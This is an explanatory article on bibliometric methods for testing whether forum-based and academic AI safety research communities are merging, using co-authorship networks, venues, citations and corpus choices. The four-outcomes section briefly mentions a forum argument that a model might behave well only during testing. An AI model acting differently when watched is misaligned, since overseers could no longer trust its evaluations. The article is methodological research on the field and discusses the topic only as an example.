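# Measuring whether forum-based and academic AI safety research are merging: co-authorship, venues and citations

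## The two research communities and what merging would look like

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The field developed in two places. *Forum-based research* here means safety work that first circulated as posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and the authors who began there. LessWrong is a discussion site that opened in 2009 with reasoning and decision-making as its main subject, and the Alignment Forum is its later sister site for alignment research. *Academic safety research* means the work of authors who began in universities or mainstream machine learning and who publish mainly in papers.

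Publication records can partly answer whether the two communities are merging, since they show who writes with whom, where they publish and whom they cite. No published study appears to have directly measured co-authorship or citation between the two. The evidence comes from studies of related divisions and from partial counts, and what a number implies about merging depends heavily on which division it describes.

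### The Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team opened a closed beta of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October. It replaced agentfoundations.org, which hosted technical discussion of one research programme, agent foundations. That programme uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would behave. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explained that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and that people with other approaches to alignment needed to be in touch with one another. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists easier entry for newcomers as a core design goal.

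The founders restated their reasons for starting a forum rather than a journal in *Welcome & FAQ!*, a 2021 guide to the site. They wrote that a well-designed forum publishes at once, lets many readers rate a piece (which they counted as a form of peer review) and makes work easy to share by link, though journals or conferences might once have been the best way to build up discussion. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on common problems and methods. The field was also hard for outsiders to learn. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, estimates in its fundraising appeal for 2026 that learning it from public material in 2017 took 200 hours or more, if it was possible at all, because so much was shared only in conversations with a few researchers. Lightcone estimates that by 2020 it took 20 to 30 hours of reading,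 but it gave both figures while asking for donations.

Anyone can read the forum, but only about 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review, a figure the team gave at the launch and again in 2021. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where any user can comment, and members can promote a LessWrong post or comment to the forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit directly to the forum. Their submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, and the forum's staff decide within three days whether to accept them. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member, and according to the 2021 guide, people are likely to be admitted only once several existing members are excited about their work.

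By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum, several times the number of members, so the membership list leaves out most forum authors. This is one reason it is hard to assign an author to either group.

These rules caused some friction with academics. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher "in academia" described applying three times and getting through only via a personal contact. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and did not want a review of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) to appear only on LessWrong, because newcomers would take it for a site about rationality. A forum administrator replied that a member is closer to a curator than to an author, and that the researchers consulted at the founding had almost unanimously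 not wanted an open forum. The administrator also conceded that the moderators might be missing relevant work, since interpretability research could already be published in computer science journals and much of it happened out of their view.

### arXiv, peer review and the conferences

Academic safety researchers, by contrast, usually post a paper first as a preprint on arXiv, a free online repository. Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991, and it now holds more than three million articles in computer science and seven other subject areas. Volunteer moderators check that a paper fits its category and has some scholarly value, but arXiv does not review it in detail.

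Getting onto arXiv has become harder. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before then, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. The rule on position papers probably affects forum authors more, since many forum posts argue for a way of seeing a problem and report no experiments. It is less clear which group the endorsement rule affects more, because it removed a shortcut that only people with an institutional address had, but doctoral students still have likely endorsers in their department and independent authors may not.

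In peer review, other researchers read a submission and write reports, which an editor or committee uses to decide whether to accept it. In most sciences this happens at journals. In machine learning the most important venues are conferences, especially three yearly ones: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit full papers by a deadline, reviewers (many of whom have also submitted papers) write reports, the authors respond, and senior reviewers recommend acceptance or rejection. Each conference also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single topic with lighter review. A workshop paper usually does not count as a formal publication, so a total that includes both workshop and main conference papers combines work held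 to quite different standards.

Conferences select papers before publishing them, whereas a non-member's post is public on LessWrong before anyone decides whether it belongs on the Alignment Forum.

Not all safety work can be published at machine learning conferences. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting selected authors to submit in 2026, argue that these conferences reward short-term gains in what systems can do over conceptual understanding, and often have no room for research outside conventional computer science. They also argue that only the most popular work on the forums gets deep expert scrutiny. They are making the case for their own venue, but if they are even partly right, some forum-based research would stay out of NeurIPS even if its authors became friendly with academics.

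### People who belong to both

The two groups overlapped from the start. The forum's 2021 guide describes its members as researchers at a handful of organisations and their collaborators. The organisations included two university institutes (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley), two AI companies (OpenAI and DeepMind) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit closely tied to LessWrong. The forum's team asked early users to rate how often they wanted to see various kinds of content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Theory of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Berkeley centre scored 4.4, and machine learning work typical of the companies' safety teams scored 4.2. Only 34 people answered, all of them invited, but they seem to have been interested in machine learning as well as theory.

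Researchers also move between the two communities. Rohin Shah compiled one of the forum's first introductory series while at the Berkeley centre, and by 2021 he was at DeepMind. The 2026 announcement of the Alignment Journal's boards includes several more examples. Paul Christiano, an adviser, originated reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs) at OpenAI, and his entry links to both a Google Scholar page and an Alignment Forum profile. Daniel Murfet, an editor, held the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at Melbourne before he became head of research at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, and his entry also links to both. The entries for Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford link to no forum profile. The boards are a poor sample of the field, since the journal set out to bring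 academics, company researchers and independent researchers together and presumably chose its people with that in mind.

Large AI companies further complicate the measurement because they employ people from both backgrounds. When a former forum author and a former professor write a company paper together, their co-authorship may reflect a shared employer more than a merging of the two research cultures.

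Evidence of merging has to show a change over time. Some people already wrote across the two communities in 2018, so finding that some do today does not show that they are merging without an earlier figure for comparison.

### Two kinds of network

In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two authors who have written something together. A paper with four authors produces six lines, one for each pair, while a post by one author produces none, even if many people argued over it in the comments. If nearly every line joins two forum authors or two academics, the two groups rarely write together.

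In a citation network, the points are papers and posts, and an arrow runs from each work to every earlier work it cites. A cross-citation is an arrow from one group's work to the other's. Unlike co-authorship, a citation doesn't require both sides to agree, so citations can run mostly in one direction. Forum posts might cite conference papers constantly, for example, and almost never be cited in return. Authors also cite work they are criticizing, so a cross-citation doesn't always indicate approval.

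Neither network captures conversation. By 2021 the Alignment Forum had about nine thousand comments and two thousand posts, but a reader's correction to an argument in a comment thread may not appear in either network. Neither may a discussion at a conference poster. Both networks also depend on the corpus, the set of papers and posts that a study counts. If the corpus contains only papers, an author who writes only posts is missing from both networks.

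### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a forum author argues in a 2018 post that a model might behave well only during testing. Several things could then happen to the idea.

In a *merger*, a forum author tests her idea with a university group. Their paper cites both forum posts and conference papers, and her co-authors soon start writing with other forum members and citing them too. In *absorption*, a university laboratory takes up the question, designs its own experiments and publishes them without her. The topic enters mainstream research without the people who raised it, and later papers cite the laboratory. In a *change of venue without mixing*, she writes up the argument with two friends from the forum, a conference accepts it, and her next paper has the same three authors. In *parallel growth*, she keeps posting, the laboratories keep working on their own questions, and both communities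 grow.

| Outcome | Co-authorship | Venues | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | The share of ties that cross between groups rises | Authors from both groups publish in the same places | Each group cites the other more |
| Absorption | Cross-group ties stay rare | Forum topics appear at conferences under academic names | Academic papers cite one another; few cite the original posts |
| Change of venue without mixing | Forum authors still write with one another | Forum authors' papers appear on arXiv and at conferences | Each group still cites mainly its own work |
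| Parallel growth | Both groups grow; cross-group ties stay rare | Forum authors stay on the forum, academics at conferences | Each group cites mainly its own work |

The number of safety papers at NeurIPS is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative. A rise fits all four rows, including parallel growth, because academic safety research can expand without help from the forum. Knowing who wrote the papers narrows the possibilities. If forum authors wrote some of them, only merger and change of venue remain, and we can distinguish those two by checking whom the forum authors are writing with.

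Co-authorship is the sharpest of the three measures because the share of papers with authors from both groups should rise only if the groups are merging. The measure has to be a share because the raw number of mixed papers can rise as both groups grow, even while each turns further inward. Co-authorship can't distinguish absorption from parallel growth, however, since cross-group ties are rare in both. Citations help a little if early academic papers on a topic cite the forum posts that raised it. If they don't, the remaining evidence is in the texts themselves, which may show whether academics are working on questions that forum authors posed first.

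The answer may also differ by topic. Interpretability already had computer science venues in 2021, but *An Alignment Journal* still listed the theory of agents among the journal's first areas of focus because its founders thought conferences served such foundational work poorly. If the two communities merged in interpretability but moved no closer in agent foundations, a single figure for the whole field could hide the difference.

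## Choosing which papers and authors to count

To measure how often forum authors and academics write together, a researcher first has to decide which works to include and which group each author belongs to. Neither question has an obvious right answer, and the choices can make the two communities look closer together or further apart.

### Posts and papers in one dataset

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, combined forum posts and arXiv papers in one dataset. Their numbers are now more than four years old, but the problem they had would also affect a study of merging today. The project began at AI Safety Camp, where people new to the field try out research in teams. The team collected every Alignment Forum post up to 21 March 2022 except event announcements, 2,138 in total, and 707 arXiv papers that they judged to be alignment research. They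 also gathered blogs, books, lecture transcripts and wikis, but most of their analysis covers the forum and arXiv.

They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only to compare alignment research against. Their analysis of forum research therefore covers only the Alignment Forum and omits any safety researcher whose LessWrong posts no member ever promoted there.

Between 2017 and 2022, output grew from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400. Most authors had written fewer than five items, but six had written more than 60. Five of the six were regular forum authors (Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano). The sixth was Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who works mostly on robot learning.

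Forum posts tended to have a single author or a team of fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had far more authors, a few of them over 60. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the forum favours speed and that large teams are slow, and that some people named on papers may have contributed little. They also note that until 2019 the forum's software didn't let all users list several authors on a post. A post that two people wrote together in 2018 may therefore appear in the data with one author, and part of any later rise in forum co-authorship could come from people using the new feature.

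The team then sorted the posts and papers by subject. A language model turned each title and abstract (or a post's opening paragraphs) into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. A clustering algorithm used these numbers to divide the texts into five groups, which the team named afterwards based on their contents and most prolific authors.

| Cluster | Subject | Most prolific authors (items) | Usual platform |
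|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) | arXiv |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
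| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping systems from acting against it | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |

Theory was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The authors were divided in much the same way. Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan are all Berkeley professors, while Garrabrant and Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Armstrong, unusually, ranked among the top five authors in four of the five clusters. In their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), the team described foundations research as insular and poorly integrated with applied work. They based this on the distance between the texts and on how few people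 wrote most of the posts. Neither measure shows who worked with whom, and the distance depended partly on which papers the team had found.

### The arXiv collapse that never happened

In the first version of the data, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. Someone studying whether forum-based and academic research were merging might have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up on papers in favor of forum posts.

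The real cause was how the team had built its list. They started from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel released in 2020, and added papers from other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. They added papers cautiously to keep irrelevant ones to a minimum. Many of the lists they used dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them since, so the newest papers were mostly missing. The forum posts had no such gap because the team had copied the whole site.

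To find the missing papers, the team trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these had cited. They set aside a fifth of the papers for testing, and on those the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. Given a random alignment paper and a random cited paper, it would therefore give the alignment paper the higher score about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time by chance. The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those with a score above 75%, a threshold unrelated to the AUC.

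This added 4,621 papers, and the drop disappeared. The number of arXiv papers now seemed to be growing as fast as the number of forum posts. The list went from three forum posts for every paper to more than two papers for every post. The new papers also filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment on the team's map of the field, so part of the apparent distance between theory and applied work had come from the missing papers.

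The team had strong grounds for discounting the drop because it knew the cause. The actual growth rate of alignment papers is much less certain. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary AI papers. If arXiv's AI section grows from 10,000 papers a year to 30,000 over a few years, the number of wrongly accepted papers rises from 500 to 1,500, which looks like growth in alignment research even if there was none. The search also missed papers filed only under machine learning, a separate arXiv section.

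The choice of threshold is also somewhat circular. The team settled on 75% partly by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored, so if the added papers read like forum posts, that is partly because of how the team selected them.

Riedel and Deibel had already found a similar drop. Their database held 73 technical papers from safety organisations for 2019 but 50 for 2020. They considered the pandemic, a shift towards blog posts and delays in hearing about new papers, but found no explanation that satisfied them, partly because papers on governance and strategy had not fallen. Their dating rule should have worked against the drop. They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it, so a paper that had been public since 2017 could count towards 2020. A study of merging has to fix its dating rule in advance, since a collaboration that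 started in 2017 would otherwise look new.

Volunteers at StampyAI, a group that answers questions about AI safety, took over the dataset from Kirchner and colleagues. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 entries, including more blogs and a selection of posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the dataset's maintainers wrote in the comments under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) that the public copy was out of date, that the code needed work and that it didn't collect comments.

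The post itself describes a newer corpus with a different weakness. Its author started with about 350 safety papers, found roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude keep those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. It misses papers that cite none of the starting papers, and it includes few blog posts. The author acknowledges both problems and has begun using StampyAI's code to add forum posts.

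### Counting by motive or by subject

"TAI" in the name of Riedel and Deibel's database stands for transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They included a paper only if concern about making such AI safe had directly motivated it and it had substantial content on the subject. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern. A paper didn't have to mention transformative AI, because some authors avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel admitted that judging motives is subjective, but they selected papers this way because they wanted to help researchers with this motive find one another, and because a list of everything relevant to safety would have been enormous.

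In their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by a list of safety organisations, about 360 items. Another 570 or so came from earlier years, other organisations and less formal sources. Only 144 were posts from the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, and Riedel described the selection of web content as "pretty random". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a central organisation on the forum side, barely appears in the 2020 data because it had stopped publishing most of its research by then.

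Choosing papers by their authors' motives probably makes the two communities look closer than they are. The academics this method includes already share forum authors' worries, and they're more likely than other academics to know those authors and write with them. The method leaves out a professor who studies the same technical problems because she wants more reliable image recognition.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, selected papers by subject. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of scientific literature, which groups papers by their citations to one another. They looked for work on robustness (making systems work under unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability, and reward learning (having a system learn its goal from people). A keyword search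 gave them 42 groups of papers. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then read samples of abstracts and kept the eight groups in which at least 40% of papers looked relevant.

The eight groups contained 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. This group is nearly five times the size of Riedel and Deibel's whole database, which generally excluded such papers because their authors usually had nearer-term aims. Toner and Acharya also noted that much of the reward learning work they found seemed to come from people who wanted robots to respond better to individual users.

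The authors put the books and papers closest to the forum's concerns in an appendix, as a ninth group of 1,268 publications on the risks and future of AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The group didn't fit any of their three subjects, and they judged only 41% of it relevant to safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, has the broadest count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* covers research on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes work on alignment and robustness, but also on biased training data and explaining a system's decisions. ETO and CSET staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO trained a classifier to apply the definition to its collection of academic literature. Forum posts aren't in that collection, and many would fail the definition anyway. The definition normally excludes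 research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or raise questions for later work are unlikely to qualify. Much of the writing on the Alignment Forum mainly reframes problems or raises such questions.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Its *AI safety* page gives 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies around 56,000 articles.

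These three totals shouldn't be read as a trend. American authors contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. A year later the figure was 11,829, although ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Replacing 2018 with a busier year should have raised the number. Most likely, ETO's source data or its records of where authors work changed between editions. Similar totals don't mean much either. ETO's *Who cares about trust* found 29,858 articles on "trustworthy AI" over five years, almost exactly its first total for safety, using a different definition and method.

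| Corpus | How its makers chose the works | Size | Posts from the Alignment Forum or LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Concern about transformative AI motivated the work | About 930 | 144 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, first version | All Alignment Forum posts and a hand-built list of papers | 2,845 | 2,138 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, after the classifier | The same, plus arXiv papers that scored above 75% | About 7,500 | 2,138 |
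| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers that cite at least three of 350 starting papers | Close to 4,000 | Very few |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation groups on three technical subjects | 15,197 | None |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | A classifier trained on a broad definition | About 56,000 | None |

Restricting a corpus to certain institutions also affects the results. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. That is about 12%, compared with ETO's estimate of 2% for all AI research. Hand-picked lists can also be small,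 such as the 200 papers used in one co-authorship analysis.

These estimates differ mainly because they count different things. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but the broad ones are poorly suited to measuring whether the two communities are merging. Forum authors are such a small minority in a corpus of 56,000 articles that papers they wrote with academics would be a tiny share of the total, however often they collaborated. If research on biased hiring software doubled, that share would fall further, even if nothing had changed between the two communities.

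### Five ways to label an author

After choosing its papers, a study has to label each author as forum-based or academic. It could base the label on where the author first published, whether they have a forum account, who employs or funds them, or whether they took part in a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

Ruth Okafor is an invented researcher. In 2018, as a doctoral student, she publishes a conference paper with her supervisor on adversarial examples. In 2020 she opens a LessWrong account under the name "tidewrack" and posts an argument that trained models might pick up the wrong goals. A member promotes the post to the Alignment Forum. She spends the summer of 2022 at MATS, a large fellowship programme, and writes a paper with her mentor there. In 2023 she returns to a university on a grant from a safety funder, and in 2025 she joins Google DeepMind.

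| Rule | Okafor's label |
|---|---|
| First venue | Academic because of the 2018 paper, or forum-based if the corpus leaves that paper out |
| Forum account | Forum-based if someone knows that she is tidewrack, otherwise academic |
| Employer | Academic until 2025, then company |
| Funder | No label in 2018, safety-funded in 2023 |
| Fellowship | No label until 2022, fellowship-linked afterwards |

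Classifying authors by first venue fits the question best, since the two communities differ in where their members began. But the classification depends on the corpus, as Okafor's case shows. ETO's definition covers adversarial examples, so in ETO's data she starts out as an academic. Riedel and Deibel would probably exclude the 2018 paper, which would make a forum post her first safety work. The rule also works less well for newcomers. Someone who posts a paper on arXiv and a summary on LessWrong in the same week has no meaningful first venue, and such authors should become more common if the communities are merging.

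Forum accounts are easy to look up, but anyone can open one on LessWrong, so counting every account holder as a forum author would include a professor who signed up only to answer a criticism of her paper. Requiring Alignment Forum membership would leave out most forum authors. A minimum number of posts would be a better test, though any particular minimum is arbitrary.

Classifying authors by employer is convenient because employers are usually listed on a paper's first page. But the label changes when someone changes jobs, and it doesn't separate forum authors from academics within a large company. An employer's paper count also depends on the rule for assigning papers to it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a survey of papers at the three big machine learning conferences, credits Google DeepMind with 42 safety papers if its staff must have led the work, and 107 if one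 author from the company is enough. The survey estimates that it missed about 10% of ties to organisations, partly because some acknowledgments are deep in an appendix.

Funding is harder to identify. Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. This method doesn't work for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which doesn't require the research groups it supports to mention it. Safety funders also pay for work in university laboratories, so classifying papers by funder includes professors who have never used the forum.

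*How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits a fellowship programme with a paper even if the programme is named only in the acknowledgments. This includes papers that would be missed by looking only at employers, but it doesn't show whether the fellow came from a doctoral programme or from LessWrong. A paper with a verified tie to a safety organisation, fellowship programme or safety funder on a tracked list is therefore better called *ecosystem-linked* than forum-based.

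The choice of label can change how a single paper is classified. Suppose Okafor and her old supervisor, who has no forum account, write together again in 2024. Their paper is a collaboration between two academics if researchers label authors by first venue and count her 2018 paper, but a collaboration between the communities if they label authors by forum account and have identified Okafor as tidewrack.

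Labels that change over time are especially risky. If two forum authors have written together for years and one takes a university job, a study that labels people by current employer will count their next paper as a collaboration between the groups, even though they already worked together. The study will also count that author's papers with new university colleagues as purely academic, though they may be the best evidence of merging in the data. A label fixed at the start of a career avoids both problems. It would still be sensible to repeat the analysis with a second labeling rule to check whether the trend holds, and to keep a separate category for people who began in both places.

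### Pseudonyms and name matching

All of this assumes we can recognise the same person in two places. The fifth most prolific author in the alignment foundations cluster, with 44 items, was "Diffractor", whose real name Kirchner and colleagues didn't give. If Diffractor has also written papers under a legal name, a program that matches names would count the two names as two people.

Failing to match an author's forum username to the name on their papers splits one person into two. This can only happen to authors who both post and publish papers, including the *bridge authors*, whose ties connect groups that would otherwise be separate. Missed matches therefore make the communities look further apart than they are. They can also create a false trend. If forum authors increasingly use their real names, perhaps because they want credit from employers, a program will match more of them each year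 and the communities will seem to converge.

Misspellings also make it harder to match authors to their work. StampyAI asks users to cite the original 2022 paper, but its suggested citation spells Kyle McDonell's surname "McDonnell" and gives the wrong arXiv number, so a program searching by either would not find the right record. The paper's list of prolific authors includes a "J. Clarck", presumably Jack Clark, whose newsletter is in StampyAI's dataset. The dataset stores authors as plain text, with no identifier to show that two spellings belong to one person.

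Looser matching fixes some of these errors but introduces others. If a program treats everyone called "J. Wang" as one author, it may merge a forum author with an unrelated professor and create a false link between the communities. Because real links may be few, a handful of false ones could change the result substantially.

The safest matches come from people who identify themselves both on the forums and in academic work, like the Alignment Journal board members whose entries link to a Google Scholar page and a forum profile. Few authors do this, so someone has to check the rest by hand. It makes sense to start with the most prolific authors and everyone who appears to connect the two groups, since errors there affect the most ties. For unresolved pseudonyms, a study can compute its results twice, once assuming that none of these authors also publish papers and once assuming that they all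 do.

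## How separation is computed from co-authorship

Once every author has a label, each tie in the co-authorship network either stays within a group or crosses between groups. The simplest measure of separation is *homophily*, the share of ties that join two members of the same group:

homophily = within-group ties ÷ all ties

If 900 of 1,000 ties join two forum authors or two academics, homophily is 90% and the cross-group share is the remaining 10%.

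Homophily is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the sizes of the groups. If forum authors had only 1% of the ties in a network, homophily would be about 98% even if nobody cared which group their co-authors came from.

### Allowing for chance

Every tie has two ends, with an author at each. Let p be the share of all tie-ends that belong to forum authors. An author with 20 ties contributes 20 ends, so p depends on how much each group collaborates as well as on how many people it contains. If ties ignored group, a tie would cross whenever its first end fell on a forum author and its second on an academic, or the reverse:

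expected cross-group share = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The *mixing ratio* compares the observed share with this one:

mixing ratio = observed cross-group share ÷ 2p(1 − p)

The measure is 0 if no co-authorship ties cross between the two groups and 1 if ties cross as often as chance would produce. It can exceed 1 if authors favour co-authors from the other group.

Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined a similar score that also works for more than two groups, the *assortativity coefficient*:

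r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢ²) ÷ (1 − Σaᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that join two members of group i, and aᵢ is that group's share of tie-ends. The sum Σeᵢᵢ is therefore homophily, and Σaᵢ² is the homophily expected by chance. The coefficient is 0 when ties form regardless of group and 1 when every tie stays within a group. For comparison, Newman got 0.62 for sexual partnerships in San Francisco, grouped by race, and 0.59 for American college football games, grouped by athletic conference.

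With two groups, 1 − Σaᵢ² equals 2p(1 − p), so the formula reduces to r = 1 − mixing ratio. Computing both r and the mixing ratio for forum authors and academics therefore adds no information.

Homophily and the mixing ratio can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a study finds 1,000 ties in an early year and 1,000 in a later one, and in each year 100 of the ties cross between the groups. Between those years, the forum group's share of tie-ends falls from 50% to 10%.

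| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between two forum authors | 450 | 50 |
| Ties between two academics | 450 | 850 |
| Cross-group ties | 100 | 100 |
| Forum authors' share of tie-ends (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Homophily | 90% | 90% |
| Expected cross-group share | 50% | 18% |
| Mixing ratio | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Assortativity coefficient | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The separation between the groups is unchanged when measured by homophily, but by the mixing ratio they have moved almost halfway from their old level of separation to full mixing. Forum authors would probably agree that the groups are mixing more, since academics now account for half of their co-author ties, up from a tenth. Academics might disagree, because forum authors now account for only 6% of theirs, down from 10%.

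The mixing ratio can rise without any increase in collaboration between the groups. Here, the number of cross-group ties was 100 at both the start and the end, but forum authors wrote much less with one another and academics wrote much more with one another. A rising ratio is consistent with merging, but anyone who reports one should also give the number of ties within each group and between them.

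### When one group is much smaller

The mixing ratio corrects for each group's share of ties, but it doesn't isolate how strongly authors prefer their own group. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) generated artificial networks with a fixed preference for same-group ties and varied only the group sizes. As the smaller group shrank, the assortativity coefficient fell towards zero.

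Suppose two authors from the same group are always four times as likely to write together as two authors from different groups. If the groups are equal in size, the model gives a homophily of 80% and a mixing ratio of 0.40. If forum authors make up only 10% of the network, homophily rises to 95% and the mixing ratio rises to 0.72. The higher homophily looks like growing separation and the higher mixing ratio looks like merging, but nobody's preferences have changed; forum authors just have fewer colleagues from their own group to write with.

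Karimi and Oliveira correct for this by dividing each cell of the table of ties by the sizes of the two groups it joins, then recomputing the coefficient. They tested the correction on real networks, including co-authorship in computer science, with authors grouped by gender. Between 1980 and 2010, the ordinary coefficient rose from 0.06 to 0.10 while women's share of authors rose from 11% to 21%. The corrected coefficient stayed at about 0.15, so most of the apparent increase in separation came from the growth in women's share.

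In the invented example, the corrected coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.55, assuming that authors in both groups have the same average number of ties. The ordinary coefficient fell to 0.44, so about two-thirds of the drop remains after the correction. Newman preferred his coefficient to an older measure partly because the older one was misleading when one group was very small, but his still has this problem to some extent. Forum authors are a small minority in most available datasets, so a study of merging should report both the ordinary and corrected coefficients.

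A single score can also hide a difference between the groups, so it is worth reporting each group's own share of cross-group ties, as with the 50% and 6% above. In the same model, if the minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority equally strongly prefers the minority, both versions of the coefficient are zero.

Small groups also make the estimate less certain. Newman suggests removing one tie at a time, recomputing the coefficient and using the changes to estimate its standard error. In the invented example, this method gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the early year and 0.05 for the later year, when only 150 ties involve a forum author.

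These errors are too small for co-authorship because the method treats ties as independent, but a paper with ten authors adds 45 ties at once. If five of its authors come from each group, 25 of those ties connect the two groups, so four such papers could supply all 100 cross-group ties in the example. Estimating the error by removing one paper at a time would be more accurate.

### Null models

A *null model* is a randomised version of the network that shows what value a measure would take by chance. Repeating the randomisation many times gives a range of chance values, whereas 2p(1 − p) gives only one. If only 1 in 1,000 randomised networks has homophily as high as the real network's, chance is a poor explanation for the real value.

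In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) trace the practice of comparing a real network with randomised versions to a 1938 study by Moreno and Jennings of 26 children at a training school for girls in New York State. Each child named three preferred dining partners. Moreno and Jennings randomised the choices by hand seven times and found that chance could explain some features of the real network but not others.

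Rewiring and label shuffling are both common for co-authorship. Rewiring cuts every tie in half and joins the loose ends at random, which changes whom each author is tied to but not how many ties they have. In a large network, the average cross-group share after rewiring is very close to 2p(1 − p). Shuffling keeps every tie in place and reassigns the group labels at random. It preserves research teams, which rewiring breaks up, but it ignores any tendency for one group to have more ties per person.

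Rewiring by joining loose ends at random can tie an author to herself, or twice to the same colleague. Fosdick and colleagues distinguish eight versions of the model by whether they allow these cases and how they count equivalent arrangements. For four authors with 2, 2, 1 and 1 ties, the chance that all four belong to one connected network can be 25%, 33% or 53%, depending on the version. In three case studies, they found that the choice of version substantially changed the conclusions.

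Ordinary rewiring also loses the grouping of authors by paper. A ten-author paper links all ten people to one another, and random rewiring almost never produces such a cluster. Ecologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked whether some bird species kept others off an island. Connor and Simberloff proposed assigning species to islands at random while preserving the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. Treating authors as species and papers as islands gives a better null model for co-authorship, because it preserves the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers by each author.

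None of this accounts for subject matter. If forum authors mostly study agent foundations and academics mostly study robustness, they will rarely write together even if they get along well. Studies of gender have dealt with the same issue. The University of Washington's *Researchers prefer same-gender co-authors, UW study shows* (2023) describes an analysis of 560,000 articles, by researchers there and at Cornell, which found that differences between fields and over time could not explain why authors tended to write with others of their own gender. A comparable test for forum authors and academics would shuffle labels only among people who work on the same subject in the same period. Any remaining separation would be harder to attribute to different interests.

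### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences
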